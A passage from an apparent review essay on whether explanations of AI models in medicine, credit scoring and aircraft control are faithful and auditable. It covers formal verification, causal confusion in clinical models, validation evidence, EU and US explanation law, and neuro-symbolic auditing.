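Formal verification can prove that a neural network obeys a rule for every input in a specified range, which no test set can establish. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that do this, such as Reluplex and Marabou. For example, they could prove that a collision-avoidance network always orders a turn when another aircraft comes within a certain distance. However, the proof covers only the numbers that reach the network, so it doesn't help if a sensor misses the other aircraft. Proofs also become exponentially harder as the network grows. An alternative is a "shield", a set of rules that overrides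 unsafe actions without explaining them. The separate safety system that stopped Kenny and colleagues' car for a cyclist worked in much the same way.

### Causes in the patient and causes in the model

Papers on medicine and credit often mix up two meanings of "causal". The word can describe an estimate of how changing a treatment would affect patients or an explanation of how changing a model's input would affect its output, and either can be right when the other is wrong.

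Suppose a drug protects the kidneys of patients with sepsis, and doctors give it mainly to the sickest:

| | Patients given the drug | Risk of kidney injury with it | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 30% | 40% |
| 100 mild cases | 10 | 8% | 10% |

The drug lowers the risk in both groups, but the expected injury rate is (24 + 0.8)/90, or 28%, among all treated patients and (8 + 9)/110, or 15%, among the untreated. A model trained without data on severity will learn to predict a higher risk for patients who received the drug. The explanation "the drug raised this patient's score" is then faithful to the model, but a doctor who withheld the drug because of it would cause harm.

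*A machine-learning-derived online prediction model based on inflammatory and nutritional composite indicators* presents a model that predicts kidney injury in patients who have both sepsis and bone-marrow cancer. It explains the predictions with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and warns that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Predicting Treatment Outcomes in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* is less careful to separate what causes a disease from what influences a model's prediction. It says that neuro-symbolic systems can encode causal relations, such as the growth of deposits in the eye raising the risk of tissue loss, and that they offer "fully traceable decision chains". The first claim does not establish the second, because a rule can be true of the disease without influencing a particular prediction.

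The same confusion can mislead borrowers. Closing a credit card might raise someone's credit score without making them more likely to repay a loan.

### Which rungs are empty

A dash means that the work cited reports no evidence of that kind.

| System | Checked faithfulness | Outside validation | Prospective trial | Routine use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast masses (Moffett and colleagues) | Location only | Two sites, with a large drop in margin accuracy | – | – |
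| Polyps (Ji and colleagues) | Weak, one concept at a time | – | – | – |
| Sleep disorders (Tan and colleagues) | By design, for the rules only | – | – | – |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Location only | Ten datasets | – | – |
| Aircraft control (Rountree and colleagues) | Yes, in simulation | – | – | – |

The two highest rungs are empty, and no system combines a strong test of faithfulness with validation at an outside site. Systematic searches support this conclusion for parts of medicine. Gorenshtein and colleagues searched four databases up to January 2026 and found that 9 of the 21 studies used external data. Their table lists none as prospective. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 45 of their 371 studies reported a link to a decision-support system and that few of those systems had reached clinics. They did not say whether any used concepts or causal models. Neither search covered skin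 photographs or newer non-language systems, so both could have missed a trial.

For credit, insurance and security, there seems to be no published study that reaches even the second rung, where researchers change the concepts or rules of a working lending, underwriting or threat-detection model and confirm that its decisions change accordingly. This conclusion is less certain than the one for medicine, because Guo and colleagues, whose search included finance, kept 150 papers but did not grade them on such a ladder.

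### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that AI for cancer diagnosis counts as high-risk, and say it is unclear whether today's opaque systems can comply. A developer could argue that clear instructions, known error rates and human oversight are enough, because the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether an explanation matches the model's computation.

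The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, including refusals of credit, a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU data-protection law may go further. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an Austrian credit-scoring case that people can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It suggested that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A lender could check this kind of counterfactual explanation by running the model again.

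The United States comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must provide the main specific reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender whose model relies on debt therefore can't give income as the reason just because an imitation of the model based on income makes similar predictions. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons. Suppose a scoring system requires 100 points:

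| Points for | Refused applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 29 | 40 |
| Credit history | 25 | 30 | 32 |
| Debt | 30 | 42 | 45 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt (12) when compared with people who only just passed, but on income (20) when compared with all applicants. The commentary allows both comparisons, and both describe the model correctly. The applicant would get different advice from each, so faithfulness alone doesn't determine a single best explanation.

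Guidance on medical devices is less demanding. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles saying that developers should communicate a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and its logic when available. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the breast and polyp models. Neither the principles nor the exemption includes a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

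### Are neuro-symbolic systems auditable by design?

Guo and colleagues argue that neuro-symbolic AI makes "inherently auditable systems" possible. They divide auditing into verification (proving that a system obeys a rule), traceability (recording the reasoning behind each decision) and correction (fixing an error without retraining the whole model). They reasonably criticize existing standards, since an audit that only confirms that a company has a risk-management process can't show whether a particular decision was right.

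Their survey can't show how often neuro-symbolic systems are auditable, because it included only papers that proposed or evaluated a system for one of these three purposes. The medical review is a fairer test. Gorenshtein and colleagues found explicit auditing features in 12 of 21 systems, and only three came with both the code and the data that an outsider would need to reproduce the results.

A system labeled neuro-symbolic may still not explain its network's decisions. *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Early Diagnosis* describes a chest X-ray system that uses Grad-CAM to produce a heat map for each disease, measures how much of the map falls inside the lungs or heart, and uses rules to turn those measurements into text. An auditor could check every rule and still not know why the network made its diagnosis, because the rules only interpret the heat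 map. Moffett and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM maps aren't necessarily faithful to the network.

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* tested several ways of explaining a model that recommends ventilator settings. The physicians in the study unanimously rejected an explanation made of rules that approximated the model. One called it "false security", and the group worried that less experienced colleagues would learn unvalidated medical rules from it.

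When the rules do make the decision, the claim is partly right. An auditor can read them, prove things about them and change them, which is much harder with a network's weights. But whether a corrected rule has the intended effect still depends on whether the network identifies the concepts correctly. If it classifies pedestrians as red lights, changing the rule for red lights will also change how the car responds to pedestrians. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, which concerns visual impairment in children, makes a more modest claim for its prototype. It says that explicit rules and proof paths make the reasoning transparent and traceable but "do not by themselves establish clinical validity or clinical usefulness".

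### Is tested performance more important than explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should worry less about explanations, because doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium without knowing why they worked. In his view, a diagnostic model needs good evidence that it helps patients, and requiring explanations could keep a more accurate model out of use.

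The results for IAIA-BL lend this argument some support. Its responses stayed on the breast mass at every site while its accuracy fell, so a doctor who trusted it because it focused on the right area would have been misled. Building explanations into a model can also limit its accuracy, as in melanoma diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues explain that their earlier classifier could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated, which made it less accurate on new images. Their later system has a separate diagnosis output that also learned from unannotated images. This improved accuracy but removed the guarantee that the diagnosis follows from the explanation.

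There is some evidence that accuracy and interpretability often don't conflict. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, a review of AI for a muscle disorder, found accuracies of 74–96% for interpretable models and 87–95% for opaque ones. It suggests that small gains in accuracy may not justify the loss of transparency. But the studies differed too much for a direct comparison, and the low ends of the two ranges were 13 points apart, a difference that could matter a great deal to patients.

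A better answer is that the performance evidence London asks for is usually missing. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared for sale, 717 of them in radiology. It found prospective testing for only about 5%. A model's performance may also change at another hospital because the images come from a different scanner, whereas a drug remains the same molecule. When performance drops, a faithful explanation can help find the cause. Moffett and colleagues could largely rule out background tissue as the reason for IAIA-BL's errors, although they couldn't identify the real one.

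Good trial results should therefore count for more than good explanations in deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic model. Faithful explanations are most useful for finding and fixing faults. Lending is different because an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the real reasons, however accurate the lender's model is.
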